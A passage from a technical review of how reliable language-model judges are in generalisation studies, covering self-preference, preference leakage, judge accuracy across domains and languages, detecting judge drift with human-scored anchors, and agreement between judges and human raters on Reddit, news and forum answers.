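This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest $a(y)$. A model reaches that maximum by always giving the judge's favourite answer, so the win rate doesn't reward variety. The same would be true with human raters who see one pair at a time. Someone reading twenty summaries in a daily digest would notice the template, but the usual test never shows a judge many of a model's outputs together. Researchers can check for repetition separately by counting stock phrases, measuring diversity, or showing raters several outputs at once.

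#### Style within a single verdict

A judge can also misjudge style on a single item, for example by overrating polished prose. Karouzos and colleagues tested one kind of style error on cooking questions. They asked their standard judge only which answer was more helpful. They asked a second version the same question, and also whether the answer sounded like a professional cook and avoided engineering jargon.

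| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Standard judge | Cooking-aware judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on engineering answers | 60.08% | 57.06% |
| DPO on engineering answers | 61.45% | 57.62% |
| SFT on cooking answers | 64.94% | 61.45% |
| DPO with pseudo-labelled cooking answers | 75.52% | 79.00% |

The researchers conclude that the standard judge had overlooked engineering-style answers, and that this partly explains the near-zero gaps in question answering. The third row makes that less certain, because a model trained on real cooking answers lost as much as the models trained on engineering answers. The second judge may simply prefer a professional tone, which the teacher's answers have and ordinary forum posts often lack.

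A judge's preference for polished text would cancel out of the gap in win rates between the two domains if the model's style differed from the references' style by the same amount in both. This is unlikely, because the Reddit references are informal summaries and the news references are bullet-point highlights. A judge may therefore give the same model-written paragraph a larger bonus against one kind of reference than against the other.

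### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured it on summaries in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*. In one version of the test, the judge scored each summary from one to five, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If GPT-4 gave 2.0 to a summary by Claude 2 and 3.0 to its own summary of the same article, the normalised score for Claude's was 2/(2+3), or 0.4. They also found that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries much better than two weaker models recognised theirs.

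A score of 0.4 may mean that GPT-4's summary was better rather than that the judge was biased, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell the difference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for judges making more mistakes on questions they find hard, including those they got wrong. It compares a judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of another model of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed 98.76% of the apparent self-preference on average. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a clear preference remained, and only 4 of 11 models fell below statistical significance. Models in the Qwen2.5 series consistently favoured their own answers.

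More capable judges don't appear to be less prone to self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Stronger judges did generally show less position bias and less sensitivity to padding.

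#### Model-written text against human work

A broader question for generalisation studies with human references is whether judges favour model-written text over human text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between products and between academic papers using descriptions written by people or language models. The models consistently leaned towards items described by a language model. These judges are now old, so current ones may have a weaker or stronger preference.

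A preference for AI text can be correct when the human work is weaker. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished research without knowing who had written them. Both preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of cases. Without the editors' verdicts, a sceptic could have dismissed the result as self-preference.

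A judge's preference for model-written text has little effect on the generalisation gap if people wrote the references for both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets and the preference is equally strong on each. It still raises both win rates, so a model can appear to beat human writers when it doesn't.

#### When the judge's relatives wrote the data

A judge may also favour text from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family and models that behave like them. In its own experiment, judges from different families rate the same answers, and no judge rates its own answers. It also records how probable each answer's wording is to the judge, to test whether an apparent family preference is a preference for familiar text.

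The bias can also enter through training data. A tested model that was trained on answers from the judge or a related model may have picked up features that the judge favors, a problem called preference leakage. Karouzos and colleagues reduced this risk by using a teacher from Meta and a judge from OpenAI. By contrast, in the instruction experiments by Kirk and colleagues, one OpenAI model wrote both the references and the answers that the SFT model was trained on, and another OpenAI model was the judge. If the judge favored OpenAI's style, that would have helped both the references and the SFT model. It could also have put the RLHF model at a disadvantage if RLHF had moved its style further from the references.

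References written by the judge are a greater problem when only one test set has them. In the safety tests by Janiak and colleagues, for example, the judge drafted the OOD references, which people then corrected, but not the ID ones. If a judge favours its own text by 0.5 in log-odds, a model that wins 60% of the time on the ID set will win about 48% on an equally difficult OOD set with references by the judge, and the 12-point drop would look like a failure to generalise. The 0.5 is an invented figure, and human corrections would probably reduce the bias, but self-preference makes the gap too large when the judge wrote only the OOD references.

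The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that produced neither the references nor the training data, and to use the same source of references for both test sets. Researchers can also have judges from several companies rate the same outputs and check whether the gap changes. Agreement among these judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang, Hou and Yang found that panels of different judges were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

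## Whether judges stay accurate when the material changes

A judge is also a trained model, and material that is new to the tested model may not be new to the judge. Researchers have to measure a judge's accuracy on each kind of material to know whether it judges cooking as well as engineering, or news as well as Reddit posts.

### Criteria that the judge doesn't apply

A judge can interpret both answers correctly and still use the wrong standard to choose between them. In the turkey example from Karouzos and colleagues, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B answered that the vegetables under the bird are there to flavour the gravy. After DPO on engineering answers, the model answered that the vegetables soak up fat and keep it off the oven floor, which prevents smoke and fires. The researchers found that their standard judge accepted such answers as helpful because the reasoning was coherent.

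Their second, cooking-aware judge, which was instructed to favour a professional cook's tone over technical jargon, scored these models 3 to 4 points lower. But those instructions reflect only one view of what the forum's users want. Many people who ask cooking questions online are home cooks, and some of them would like technical explanations, such as why the fat smokes.

The score changes also don't follow the amount of cooking data in training:

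| Data in the SFT stage | Change for SFT alone | Change with DPO added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering answers | −3.02 | −3.83 |
| Engineering and cooking answers | −0.44 | +2.14 |
| Cooking answers | −3.49 | −2.77 |
| The teacher's cooking answers | +1.56 | +3.48 |

Models whose SFT stage used only cooking answers lost more under the second judge than models trained on a mixture. If that judge mainly penalised engineering habits, the cooking-only models should have lost less, so the table doesn't show how much the standard judge had overlooked.

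These scores also should not be used to calculate a new gap. The source-only DPO model won about 64% of the engineering comparisons under the standard judge. Subtracting its cooking score under the same judge gives a gap of between 2 and 3 points. Subtracting its cooking score under the second judge gives more than 6, but that compares results from two different sets of instructions. A fair test would need an engineering-aware judge for the engineering questions, and ratings from members of both forums to check that the two prompts describe what those members value.

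### Answers that the judge can't check

Sometimes a judge can't apply a criterion that everyone agrees on, such as whether an answer is correct. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with hard questions that have known answers, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers in each of the 350 pairs come from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in style.

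The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and scores a point only if it identifies the right answer overall. It may call a tie in one order, but contradictory verdicts count as a mistake. GPT-4o scored 50.86% with a simple prompt and 56.57% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the first score as no better than guessing, which is slightly harsh. A judge that chose at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. A judge would score 50% if its choices were unrelated to correctness but never depended on the order.

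The researchers then had four models solve the same problems:

| Model | Problems solved | Pairs judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 54.57% | 56.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% | 64.29% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.71% | 56.86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% | 47.14% |

Models that solved more of the problems also judged more of the pairs correctly. But the sample is only four models, and although the two scores match closely overall, they differ widely within subjects. In maths, GPT-4o judged 75% of the pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems. In coding, it judged 60% of the pairs correctly but solved 74% of the problems. It may be easier to spot mistakes in a calculation than to spot mistakes in a program without running it.

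Models were particularly bad at detecting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's fell by less than 3 points, so the second set was only slightly harder in general, and most of Claude's drop seems to come from judging its own answers, whose mistakes it was likely to find plausible.

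Judges have improved a great deal since. In tests Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%. The tests counted single verdicts, which is easier than requiring the same result in both orders, but GPT-4o scored only 66.7% on the same measure, about 30 points below the best judges. Cheaper judges remain well behind, with GPT-5.4-mini at 69.6% and the full GPT-5.4 at 81.2%.

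A developer can also give the judge an answer key. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected human labels of correctness for 1,200 model answers and found that judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a correct answer written by a person made up for much of this weakness. With good keys, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human annotators more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with keys written by a model. For a new domain, though, someone has to write the keys. Forum data doesn't always supply them; the preferred answer to the turkey question, for example, recommends potatoes and would be little use as a key.

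Of the two tasks in the main generalisation studies, a drop in the judge's ability to check facts is a more serious worry for question answering than for summarisation. A judge of news summaries can check each claim against the article in its prompt, but a judge of cooking advice has only the question and two answers, so it must rely on its training to assess whether green beans will burn under a turkey.

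### Newer answers and unseen questions

None of this shows that unfamiliar material makes a judge less accurate, since hard questions can be difficult even for a judge trained on similar ones. Testing the effect of unfamiliarity requires control over the judge's training data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained their own judges and then changed either the answers or the questions.

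The researchers sorted the models that wrote the answers into a weak group, mostly older models, and a strong group. On competition maths problems, the weak models solved 17% to 26% on a single attempt and the strong ones 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. Both groups answered the same questions, so a difference in scores couldn't come from the questions. The researchers fine-tuned three judges on about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other, using SFT, DPO or both, with explanations written by GPT-4o as examples.

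The table gives the results for SFT and DPO combined, on questions that weren't in the training set. A judge was counted as correct only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation.

| Judge | Training | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.79% | 27.76% |
| | On weak models' answers | 58.47% | 55.29% |
| | On strong models' answers | 57.60% | 59.27% |
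| Ministral-8B | None | 33.81% | 29.14% |
| | On weak models' answers | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| | On strong models' answers | 58.82% | 60.86% |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| | On weak models' answers | 71.41% | 65.21% |
| | On strong models' answers | 68.52% | 71.14% |

Every judge trained on the weak models' answers did worse on the strong models' answers, but so did the untrained judges. The average drop for the three judges was 3.5 points before training and 3.6 points after it, averaged over all three training methods. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on weak models' answers don't generalise to newer models, but on this evidence the whole drop could be due to subtler mistakes in the strong models' answers.

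The results from judges trained on strong models' answers are better evidence that familiarity matters. These judges scored 4.1 points higher on average than judges trained on weak answers when judging strong answers, and only about 1 point lower when judging weak ones. Eight of the nine also scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones, the reverse of the pattern before training. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers was a poor substitute. With DPO, it raised accuracy on strong answers and unseen questions by 3.3 points for Llama but by less than 1 point for the other two judges.

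New questions had a larger effect. Mistral-24B, trained with both methods on strong models' answers, judged 81% of pairs correctly when the questions had appeared in its training data with different answers, and 71% when they hadn't. Before training, its accuracy on the two sets of questions differed by at most half a point, so the unseen questions weren't harder. The trained judge had presumably learned some of the solutions. Someone who validated it on questions from its training set would overestimate its accuracy on new questions by 10 points, even if all the answers were new.

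These judges checked maths, and stronger answers had less effect on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Generalisation studies also tend to use general-purpose judges, not ones trained on a few thousand similar questions. The results apply most directly to a team that trains a small judge on its own Reddit comparisons to save money and then uses it on news.

### A good judge on one benchmark

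Researchers often choose a judge because it agreed with people on a well-known benchmark. How much this says about its accuracy elsewhere depends on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on MT-bench, where the labels are expert preferences, on JudgeBench, where they are correct answers, and on RewardBench, which contains 2,981 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. These are some of the results:

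| Judge | MT-bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 92.0% |

Ranked by Cohen's kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The MT-bench ranks mean little by themselves. All 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, with an average of 0.6 points between neighbours, so random error could easily move a judge several places. The differences on JudgeBench are much too large to be explained by random error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama are less than a point apart on MT-bench but 30 points apart on JudgeBench, where the task is to find the correct answer.

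A good result on MT-bench therefore doesn't show that a judge can check facts. It may not even show that the judge predicts preferences better than an ordinary one, because the experts often disagree with each other and no judge can match all of them.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the answers instead of the benchmark. Their software, from the research organisation RAND, makes some edits that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing a response or adding blank lines, and others that should reverse it. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model on safety tests, school essays and records of AI agents at work. No judge was reliable on everything. Layout changes tended to disrupt judgments more than paraphrases did, and the judges were more consistent on yes-or-no safety verdicts than on essay scores from 1 to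 6.

Most of these tests had only 10 items, so a single verdict moves a score by 10 points. The essay results also look worse than they are, because the main measure counts a 4 as a complete miss when the correct score is 5. On average, the judges were only a quarter to half a point off, and their scores correlated with the correct ones at 0.90 or higher. A win rate derived from such scores would still be less reliable when two answers are close in quality.

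Judges can lose more accuracy on adversarial material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the accuracy of several safety judges fell close to chance when the attack method, the attacked model and the category of harm varied. But the study included only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases.

### Other languages

Norman and colleagues used only English benchmarks, and Karouzos and colleagues used only English data. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges on five tasks in 25 languages. Their consistency between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Consistency was worst for languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

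A judge that gives different verdicts on the same content in two languages must be wrong in at least one of them, though a consistent judge can also be wrong. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on English and tests it on Swahili, part of any change in win rate may come from the judge being worse at Swahili. These five judges are older than today's best, which may do better.

### Where strong judges transfer well

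There is much better reason to trust a strong judge on new material now than in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the two highest kappas on both MT-bench and JudgeBench, and on RewardBench they were within 2 points of each other, at or near the top. These tests cover chat, mathematics, coding and safety, and they use quite different kinds of labels. A judge that does well on all of them is unlikely to fail just because the topic of a summary changes from personal life to football.

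Human disagreement also makes some judges look worse than they are. On a set of answers to technical questions, Yang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.62 for the best judge, compared with 0.56 between people. The best judge still had room to improve on PandaLM, a broad collection of paired answers, where it reached 0.75, compared with 0.92 between people.

Strong judges seem to stay most accurate on new material when they could do the task themselves or have the evidence in the prompt, and when people broadly agree on what makes a good answer. Reddit-to-news tests meet the first condition fairly well. The tested models are small and the judge can read the article, so a strong judge should usually be able to catch factual errors. The second condition is less clearly met, because readers may disagree about how much detail a news summary needs. A judge can read an article accurately and still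 prefer a longer or more formal summary than readers would.

Researchers use cheaper judges, such as GPT-5-nano, to save money. GPT-5-nano may be accurate enough for summaries, but the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for GPT-4 in older studies don't establish that it is.

### Replacing the judge

Companies retire old models and release new ones, so papers from different years seldom use the same judge. A change of judge can alter a win rate a great deal even when every output stays the same. Take the example judge with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%, and a replacement with 90% and 80%. If people prefer the model on 60% of ID prompts and 40% of OOD prompts, the results are:

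| Rater | ID win rate | OOD win rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Old judge | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| New judge | 52% | 38% | 14 |

The new judge's win rates are 14 points lower on the ID test set and 16 points lower on the OOD test set, but its gap is only 2 points larger. Gaps are therefore easier to compare between papers than win rates, as long as each judge's error rates are the same on both test sets. The gap is most distorted when the judge changes between the two tests. If the old judge had rated the ID outputs and the new one the OOD outputs, the gap would have been 28 points.

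A better judge doesn't necessarily bring the same improvement to both sets. Yang and colleagues compared models from the Qwen3 series, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on four collections of human-labelled answers:

| Collection | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (broad range of pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
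| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A judge almost 19 times larger was 21.5 points more accurate on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Its lower score on the technical answers could be chance, because that set has only 200 items. If an ID set resembled PandaLM and an OOD set resembled LLMBar, switching to the larger judge would change the error rates only on the OOD set. The gap between the ID and OOD win rates could then grow or shrink even though the tested model was the same.

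A small upgrade to the judge could also change the win rates. Successive versions of MiniMax's models differed by at most 2.2 points in accuracy on the paired collections, and none of those differences was statistically significant. But two judges that are each right on 80% of items can produce win rates 40 points apart if one judge's mistakes all favour the tested model and the other's all favour the reference.

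The simplest remedy is to save every output, so that a new judge can rate the old answers as well as the new ones. Researchers should also record the exact version of the judge, because the model behind a product name can change without notice. Karouzos and colleagues did this with a dated release of GPT-5-nano, which makes their results easier to repeat for as long as the company offers that release.

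### Drift in the judge and drift in the system

Silent changes to the judge are a bigger problem for companies that monitor a product continuously. When the judge's average score for a chatbot falls, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which has happened.

Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside a fixed set of responses with human scores, called anchors. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these old responses, so if the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

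Li measures the difference for an anchor $a$ as

$$\tilde g = \frac{y(a) - h(a) + 1}{2},$$

where $y(a)$ is the judge's current score and $h(a)$ the human score, both between 0 and 1. Let $\tilde q_0$ be the average of this quantity when monitoring began. The test for a stricter judge works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies its total after each anchor by

$$1 + \lambda(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g),$$

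where $\lambda$ is a stake fixed before the new score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the total doesn't grow on average. If the judge has become stricter, $\tilde g$ tends to fall below $\tilde q_0$ and the total rises. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, detects a more lenient judge.

A series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever multiplying its starting money by 40, however often someone checks. With one scoring criterion and two directions, an alarm at 40 times the starting money therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the stake is 1 and the judge scores every anchor 0.1 lower than before, each anchor multiplies the total by 1.05, and the alarm goes off after 76 anchors. Real scores vary, so it would usually take longer.

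A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. When Li tried this on data in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, because each additional test is another chance for a false positive.

A change in the judge can also set off the main alarm, which is meant to detect a worse chatbot. Li's rule therefore attributes the main alarm to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows within a set number of items, and to the chatbot otherwise. The anchors have to be frequent enough for their alarm to go off in time. In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. In another, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores enough to disturb the main monitor. With a window of 300 items, the method was correct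 in 110 of 120 runs. On Reddit summaries, where the prompt had a larger effect, it was correct in all 240.

If both the judge and the chatbot have changed, the rule flags only the judge, so a team would need to re-rate recent responses before concluding that the chatbot is fine.

Anchors help less with the generalisation gap, where the material changes but the judge may not. Suppose a summariser trained on Reddit starts to receive news articles, and the judge has always scored news summaries too low. The summariser's scores will fall while the Reddit anchors' scores stay the same, so the rule will attribute the whole drop to the summariser. To detect the judge's part in the drop, the team would need to compare its errors on anchors from both kinds of text, which means asking people to score some of the news summaries as well.

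## What comparisons with human raters show

A judge's win rates need to be checked against human ratings, just as the anchor method for detecting drift needs anchors that people have already scored. Most papers that report win rates include or cite a comparison with human raters. In most of these comparisons, the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. All three studies that measured the drop from Reddit to news rely on this finding, but only one compared its judge with people on news summaries.

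### The case for parity

If a judge agrees with each person as often as another person would, replacing a human rater with the judge does no more harm than hiring a different rater, which few reviewers would treat as a reason to reject a study. The judge is also cheap enough to rate thousands of prompts, which removes much of the random error in a small human study.

The evidence for parity goes well beyond GPT-4's results on MT-bench. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with people on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and the paper places 27 of the judges at human level, including open models such as Mixtral 8x22B, at 0.813. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judges against five experts on three criteria:

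| Criterion | Judge and experts, kappa | Pairs of experts, kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

No single lenient expert produced this result, since each of the five agreed with the judge at a kappa between 0.66 and 0.88.

Both papers used fairly definite criteria, but which of two summaries is better is partly a matter of taste. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 collections of human annotations, three of which contain news summaries. On QAGS, where people judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, GPT-4o's kappa with people was 0.72, and a typical individual's kappa with the pooled human verdict was 0.74. On NewsRoom, where people rated the quality of summaries, the correlations were 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for an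 individual. But on SummEval, which contains ratings of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.35, while that of the open model Mixtral 8x22B was 0.54. Newer judges may do better, but GPT-4o's results varied widely even within news summaries.

### GPT-4 and 25 volunteers on Reddit summaries

In the human study for *Direct Preference Optimization*, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a background in computer science, each compared 25 pairs of Reddit summaries. One summary in every pair came from the PPO model at temperature 0, its best setting. The other came from DPO, SFT, or PPO at temperature 1, chosen to cover a wide range of quality. Two people rated each pair where the other summary came from DPO or PPO, but only one rated each pair where it came from SFT. The researchers dropped ties, about 1% of the judgements.

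GPT-4 rated the summaries with two prompts. The criterion in the simple prompt is which summary better covers the most important points. The concise prompt adds that a summary should leave out unimportant details.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
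| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order as human raters did. Where the paper reports both agreement rates, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could rank models of clearly different quality on Reddit posts.

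The win rates depended on the prompt, however. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO, while people preferred DPO. The volunteers had answered the simple question, but GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than they did, and came close to their answers only with the extra instruction in the concise prompt. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because it matched the human win rates better. They chose it using the same ratings they cite to support it, which slightly overstates its agreement with people, but the effect should be small because they had only two prompts to choose from.

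GPT-4's largest error was on SFT. With the concise prompt, it gave SFT a win rate 11 points lower than people did, even though it agreed with them 79% of the time. These two figures imply that in about 16 of every 100 comparisons the person chose SFT and GPT-4 chose PPO, while the reverse happened in about 5. With 122 judgements, the margin of error on the 11-point gap is about 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. GPT-4 agreed with people less often on DPO, but its win rate was only 4 points too low because the disagreements nearly cancelled out, with about 18 in every 100 comparisons going against DPO and 15 in its favor.

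The same arithmetic gives approximate error rates for GPT-4 with the concise prompt, if each human judgement counts as correct:

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 63% | 41% |
| Specificity | 65% | 91% | 94% |

The last sensitivity is estimated from only about 34 human votes for PPO at temperature 1. Still, error rates differ widely between models even with the same judge, prompt and kind of post. If they vary this much within Reddit, there is little reason to assume that they stay constant between Reddit and news.

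The volunteers didn't rate any news summaries or compare a model's summary with a human-written one, so their ratings don't test the win rates GPT-4 gave on news, 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

### The human check on news summaries

Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 in two ways, both of which included news. In the first, GPT-4 chose the better summary from pairs that people had already compared for Stiennon and colleagues' project. It agreed with the human rater on 71.7% of Reddit pairs and 65.5% of news pairs. Two people agreed with each other about as often, on roughly 70% of Reddit pairs and 66% of news pairs.

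A judge that always sided with the majority could do better than that, reaching about 82% on Reddit and 78% on news if people vote independently. The true limits may be lower, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs, but they should be at least 75.8% for Reddit and 71.6% for news, because the study's own reward model scored that well on the same kind of data. GPT-4 therefore fell short of the limit by at least 4 points on Reddit and 6 on news. The reward model had an advantage because it was trained on Reddit choices made for the same project.

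These pairs came from an earlier project's models, so Kirk and colleagues ran a second check on summaries from their own models. They took 25 prompts from each test set and compared the SFT and RLHF summaries with the reference summaries. Two people labelled each of the 100 comparisons.

| Model and rater | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, GPT-4 | 40% | 8% | 32 |
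| SFT, people | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| RLHF, GPT-4 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| RLHF, people | 48% | 30% | 18 |

In GPT-4's ratings, SFT lost twice as much performance as RLHF on out-of-distribution data, but in human ratings, RLHF lost more. The two sets of ratings therefore support opposite conclusions about which method generalises better.

Neither answer is reliable, because each set has only 25 prompts. This gives a gap a standard error of about 13 points, or a 95% margin of about 26 points either way. The noise is visible in GPT-4's own results, where the gaps for the two methods are fairly similar on the full test sets but 16 points apart in this sample.

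The difference between GPT-4 and people on a single set is easier to measure, because both rated the same summaries. On news, GPT-4's win rate for SFT was 22 points lower than people's, with a margin of error of about 19 points even if the two labels for each article count as one. GPT-4 probably rated these summaries less favourably than the labellers did, although this is the largest of four differences and chance may have exaggerated it. On Reddit, GPT-4 and people gave SFT the same win rate. The judge therefore appears to have added 22 points to SFT's gap between the two sets, but the margin of error for that figure is about 28 points, because it includes random error from both.

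Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments agreed well with people's, both on individual comparisons and in aggregate. The claim of aggregate agreement is hard to accept for SFT on news, where the win rate is 8% when GPT-4 judges and 30% when people do. If the difference is real, it affects the study's central comparison, because rating SFT's news summaries too low makes RLHF look better at generalising.

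For instruction following, the researchers relied on published evidence that the AlpacaEval judge agrees with people and did not check this themselves. Their clearest result in favour of RLHF, on Sequential Instructions, therefore comes from a judge they didn't compare with people on those multi-step prompts.

### Agreement when one side usually wins

The agreement figures from the second check, 69% to 74% in all four comparisons, are less reassuring than they look. People preferred the reference on 70% of the news articles, so always choosing the reference would have matched their preferences on those articles 70% of the time.

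The table compares GPT-4 with that rule. The paper doesn't report the rule's agreement or the kappas, but both follow from its rounded figures.

| Comparison | Always choose the reference | GPT-4 | GPT-4's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, RLHF | 52% | 69% | 0.38 |
| Reddit, SFT | 60% | 72% | 0.42 |
| News, RLHF | 70% | 74% | 0.34 |
| News, SFT | 70% | 72% | 0.16 |

GPT-4 beat the rule by 17 and 12 points on Reddit, but by only 4 and 2 on news. In a sample this small, the news margins are no evidence that GPT-4 could tell good summaries from bad ones. The rule's agreement on news is high only because the models were weak. The rule would give every model a win rate of 0% on both test sets, and so a generalisation gap of zero.

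This problem is likely to recur in studies of generalisation. When a model gets worse on unfamiliar material, human raters prefer the reference answer more often, so a judge's bias towards the reference raises its agreement with them. Agreement can therefore hold steady or rise on the OOD set even as the judge gets worse at recognising the model's good answers.

Similarly, in the human study in *Direct Preference Optimization*, PPO at temperature 1 won only 17% of the human votes, so always choosing its opponent would match people 83% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 85% of the time, which is barely better. Its kappa there is about 0.40, compared with 0.54 between two people, a difference that is hard to see in the raw agreement rates of 85% and 87%. For SFT, always choosing the opponent would match people only 57% of the time, and GPT-4 reached 79%, a kappa of 0.56. That was its highest kappa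 of the three comparisons, yet its win rate for SFT was the furthest from people's, so a judge can easily beat the simple rule and still report the wrong win rate.

Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges on MT-bench, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. But with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, not the 0.48 or so that they report. Ties probably explain most of the remaining difference, because the raw figures exclude items that people called ties and the kappas seem to include them. GPT-4's original MT-bench result is consistent with this explanation, since 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is a third. The low kappas may mostly reflect disagreement about which answers are equally good, rather than one side usually winning.

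### Questions for engineers and cooks

Karouzos and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-nano, with human raters only on question answering. They sampled 60 pairs of answers from each forum, covering their different training settings, and three volunteers rated each set. The volunteers answered the same question as the judge (which answer was more helpful) and could also choose a tie, but the results exclude ties.

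| | Engineering: agreement | Engineering: kappa | Cooking: agreement | Cooking: kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 and judge | 78.0% | 0.55 | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Annotator 2 and judge | 72.5% | 0.23 | 80.0% | 0.30 |
| Annotator 3 and judge | 61.7% | 0.25 | 61.8% | 0.22 |
| Average between annotators | 69.3% | 0.25 | 77.2% | 0.30 |

The judge agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Its average agreement was 71% on engineering and 72% on cooking, and its average kappa was slightly higher than the annotators' own in both domains. These results show no sign that the judge performed worse on cooking.

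But the kappas are low for people as well as for the judge, so matching human agreement is a modest achievement. The judge and the annotators disagreed on almost 30% of the items in each domain. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators preferred the model's answer, so we can't tell whether those disagreements favoured the model on one forum and the reference on the other.

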